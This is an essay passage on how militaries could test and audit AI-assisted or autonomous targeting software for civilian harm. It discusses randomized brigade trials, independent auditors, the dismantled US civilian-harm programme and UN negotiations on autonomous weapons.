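Randomly assigning attacks to human pilots or autonomous drones would make civilians near the front subjects in a study they never agreed to join. This objection is serious enough to rule out some designs. If a commander has good reason to think a pilot would be safer than the software in a particular village, choosing between them at random would breach the legal duty of precautions. Doctors, similarly, may assign treatments at random only while the evidence doesn't clearly favour one of them, a condition known as equipoise. Tests before deployment would therefore have to show that the autonomous drones are safe enough for the evidence not to clearly favour pilots.

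Randomizing the order in which brigades receive the software is easier to defend because it doesn't determine whom the army attacks. Each attack must still be lawful, and the commander can take back control from the software whenever that seems safer. Analysts can allow for these overrides by comparing brigades according to their random assignment, regardless of whether the software or a person flew each attack.

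Suppose one group is assigned to use the software and the other to use pilots, and each makes 100 attacks, 80 ordinary and 20 risky. In both groups, four ordinary attacks and five risky ones harm civilians, so the software makes no difference. But commanders in the software group gave all 20 risky attacks to pilots. If analysts compare attacks by who flew them, civilians were harmed in 4 of the software's 80 attacks (5%) and 14 of the pilots' 120 (12%). Comparing the groups as assigned gives the correct result, 9 in 100 for each.

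Human Rights Watch argues that armies are adopting AI faster than they can test it, and that the battlefield has in practice become a testing ground. If an army is going to issue the software to its brigades anyway, people near the front will be exposed to it with or without a trial. A trial would expose fewer of them at first and might lead the army to withdraw a bad system.

Human Rights Watch would probably not accept this reply. It maintains that armies can't improve a system by trying it on real people instead of establishing its behaviour beforehand. The protocol requires the system to pass other tests before any field trial, so the trials don't replace that earlier work. But Human Rights Watch also says that tests and simulations give only a partial picture, so a strict reading of its principle would rule out the field stages entirely. That position is coherent for someone who thinks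 armies shouldn't use these systems, but it is less useful for deciding between a controlled introduction and an uncontrolled one.

The objection is stronger where the software leads to extra attacks. A brigade that no longer needs a pilot for each drone may attack vehicles it would otherwise have left alone, and people may die who would have lived without the trial. The army could prevent this by having commanders approve each attack before they learn whether a pilot or the software will carry it out. The trial would then show whether the software makes a given attack safer, but not whether it increases the number of attacks. If the evidence favours neither method, an army could start by comparing individual attacks this way, and compare whole brigades only if the software does well.

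### Can anyone audit a secret weapon?

Armies keep their strike records secret, and an enemy could learn from published validation results. If the results showed that the system rarely attacks anything near an ambulance, fighters might start travelling beside ambulances.

An auditor with a security clearance could solve much of this. Investigators would report what happened at each site, much as Khan and Gopal did in Iraq. The auditor would match their findings to the log and publish the totals for each group some months later. To expose any tampering, the army could give the auditor a cryptographic hash of the log every day, a short code calculated from the entries that would no longer match if somebody changed one of them.

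Manufacturers and governments also want to protect the software. At United Nations talks in September 2026, Turkey said that nothing in the text under discussion should require states to share source code or training data, according to a United Nations transcript. An auditor could still test the strike claim without them, because comparing two rates of harm requires knowing where the drones attacked and who was hurt, not how the software works. The code matters when engineers want to know why a system failed, or whether it would fail somewhere else.

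If the army publishes only one total for all terrain, outsiders can't tell whether the system does badly in towns. A legislative committee could review the full breakdown in private, which is how many countries already oversee their intelligence agencies. That is a weaker check than publishing the breakdown, but much better than the army's own statement that the results were good.

### What the United States built and then dismantled

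The Pentagon's 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm, which contained 133 actions, would have supplied several parts of the protocol, although it was not a programme for testing AI. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the plan called for staff to map where civilians were in real time and to analyse the risks in more depth before an attack. The Army revived a school for red teams and began building the shared database of civilian harm. Developers had finished three of five planned test releases of the database, with standard forms for reporting incidents, before the Army stopped paying. The DoD Inspector General describes this work in report DOWIG-2026-084, issued in May 2026.

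Even at its height, the programme had no agreed way of showing whether it worked. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that some officials didn't know what would count as an improvement. It recommended that the department set performance goals and measures, and the department refused. This weakens a claim that current and former officials made to Allam, that the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the past year. The measures would have helped to test that claim. The officials may well be right, given what similar changes seem to have achieved in Afghanistan, but their claim about what would have happened is as untested as the claim that AI spares civilians.

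The programme began to decline in February 2025, when the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the Secretary of the Army each proposed abolishing or shrinking its central office, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. By March, one regional command had largely stopped its work on civilian harm. In May, the department asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the centre to exist. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had not announced a decision by April 2026. By then the steering committee had long stopped meeting and many of the staff had left.

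Officials told Turse that the nine people who remain at the centre may not investigate major incidents such as the strike on the school in Minab. In May 2026 the commander of the war with Iran said that US forces had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The Intercept (2026) points out that the abandoned database could have helped. A military without this ability cannot carry out the sixth step of the protocol for any weapon, autonomous or not.

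The centre's planned AI assistant could help sort thousands of local reports by place and date. But if it relied on the same images and labels as the targeting software, it would tend to confirm that software's mistakes about who was a civilian. The centre could test the assistant on old cases in which investigators visited the site, without giving it their findings, and count how many harmful strikes it dismissed.

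Members of Congress say that the cuts are illegal. Army Times (2026) reports that Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told the Army's leader so at a hearing. The Intercept (2026) quotes a July letter in which Senator Elizabeth Warren and nine other lawmakers made a similar complaint. The Pentagon's policy chief replied to the Inspector General that the centre meets the legal requirement because it still has full-time staff. The Inspector General disagreed, because the law also lists tasks for the centre, and three of the centre's nine statutory purposes depended on the database.

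Rose and Allam (2026) reported in August that the backlash could lead to a partial restoration of the programme (*Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*). The department expects to finish reviewing its civilian harm policy by the end of 2026. For a trial of targeting software, restoring the database and the investigators would matter more than restoring the committee.

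### Who could act as auditor?

The Pentagon's operational test office would be a natural choice for the early steps, since it already evaluates weapons independently of the services that buy them. But it would need more testers to run trials of software that changes every month, and in May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff by about half, to 46 people. The proposed budget cut would shrink it further.

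The Inspector General can demand documents that outsiders never see, but when the office reviewed the civilian harm programme, officials refused to let its staff observe a steering committee meeting or use the tool that tracked the plan's progress. Neither of its two recommendations had been resolved when the report came out. Just Security reports that the administration dismissed the previous Inspector General, and that his successor's earlier affiliation with the administration has raised doubts about the office's independence. The report was critical of the department, which is some evidence that the staff can still do critical work, but a former head of harm assessments at the centre called the report a "whitewash".

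The Government Accountability Office would be a better auditor for a trial because it answers to Congress. It has no investigators in war zones, so it would need groups like Airwars to collect local reports and visit sites. The test office could oversee the exercises and receive the daily log. With the work split this way, each body would see only part of the evidence and could blame the others for gaps. But outsiders would have little reason to trust a trial in which one office chose the measure, kept the log, assessed the casualties and announced the result.

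### Britain

Britain is less prepared for this kind of validation. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, published by the charity Action on Armed Violence, criticises the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm while it plans for autonomous targeting. The Royal Air Force claims to have killed just one civilian in Iraq and Syria, which suggests its official count would be of little use as a baseline. If the true baseline is unknown and the recorded one is almost zero, any honest investigation of a new system would make it look worse than the pilots it replaced.

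Britain does measure other effects of AI. At a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025, British forces tested Project ASGARD, a prototype digital targeting system. Human Rights Watch reports that the system's backers presented it as a way to double the army's lethality by cutting the time between finding a target and attacking it from hours or days to minutes. The army could have used the same exercise to count simulated civilian casualties with and without the system. It would have needed people to play civilians, a second unit to work through the same situations without the system, and someone to compare the results.

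### Proposals for testing rules

Margulies would borrow three procedures from the law that governs US federal agencies. Before changing a policy, a military would publish a civilian impact statement, modelled on the environmental impact statements that builders prepare for dams and roads. The military would also explain its choice and invite comments from other parts of government and from outside organisations. He argues that the duty to take constant care already obliges states to make efforts of this general kind, but he suggests the specific procedures for future law.

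Public comment would suit the first two steps of the protocol well. A group that had studied past strikes could point out, before the trial began, that the army had chosen an easy comparison or left out injuries. The impact statement is more doubtful on its own because it is a forecast, like a collateral damage estimate, and militaries have a poor record of checking such estimates against what happened. The statement should therefore include the date on which the army will publish the actual figures.

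Human Rights Watch proposes a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until states have ensured meaningful human control, reliable data, and systems that people can predict, explain and trace. Its briefing deals with decision-support systems because the organization wants a separate treaty on autonomous weapons. The briefing also calls for immediate openness about how armies use AI and how this affects civilians, and for shared good practice on testing, auditing and reviews after attacks.

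Traceability and openness would give outsiders the log they now lack. A moratorium would stop whatever harm untested systems are causing and give armies a reason to finish their tests. But none of the conditions for lifting it requires comparing a system's strikes with those that people direct unaided. A system could be predictable, explainable and under human control, and still lead to more civilian harm than its users would cause without it. Human Rights Watch does want states to reaffirm that AI should not lower the standard of civilian protection, and a required comparison would test whether a system meets that principle.

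### What the UN conference left open

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of government experts has been drafting elements of a possible agreement. Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), says states "should" test and evaluate these weapons, including through realistic simulations, and "should" review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon finds and attacks targets. It also says they "must" be able to investigate incidents that may involve violations of the law.

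These provisions overlap with the third step of the protocol and part of the sixth, but they don't include a comparison with human-directed strikes. The duty to investigate also wouldn't cover much of the harm, because an attack can kill bystanders without violating the law. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, wants every provision for preventing harm to become a legal requirement. It also wants to delete the word "significant" from the rule on modifications, and it warns against relying on simulations. Both points are sound, since a small software change can have a large effect that nobody notices until testing.

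The experts adopted a final version by consensus on 4 September 2026. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, their chair said the text's risk-reduction measures are based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's expected effects in different circumstances. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing.

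The review conference in November gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work out an instrument, and postponed the decision on whether it will be binding (Jurist, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). It is therefore also undecided whether testing will become a duty or remain a recommendation. The experts must agree on the text by consensus, and Russia held out until the other delegations had removed even the word "negotiate" from the experts' mandate (Løvold, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026). Any government that opposes a testing rule can block it in the same way. At the September meeting, Russia had opposed new restrictions partly because it sees big advantages in autonomous weapons for reducing harmful effects under humanitarian law, but the transcript of its statement contains no figures to support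 this.
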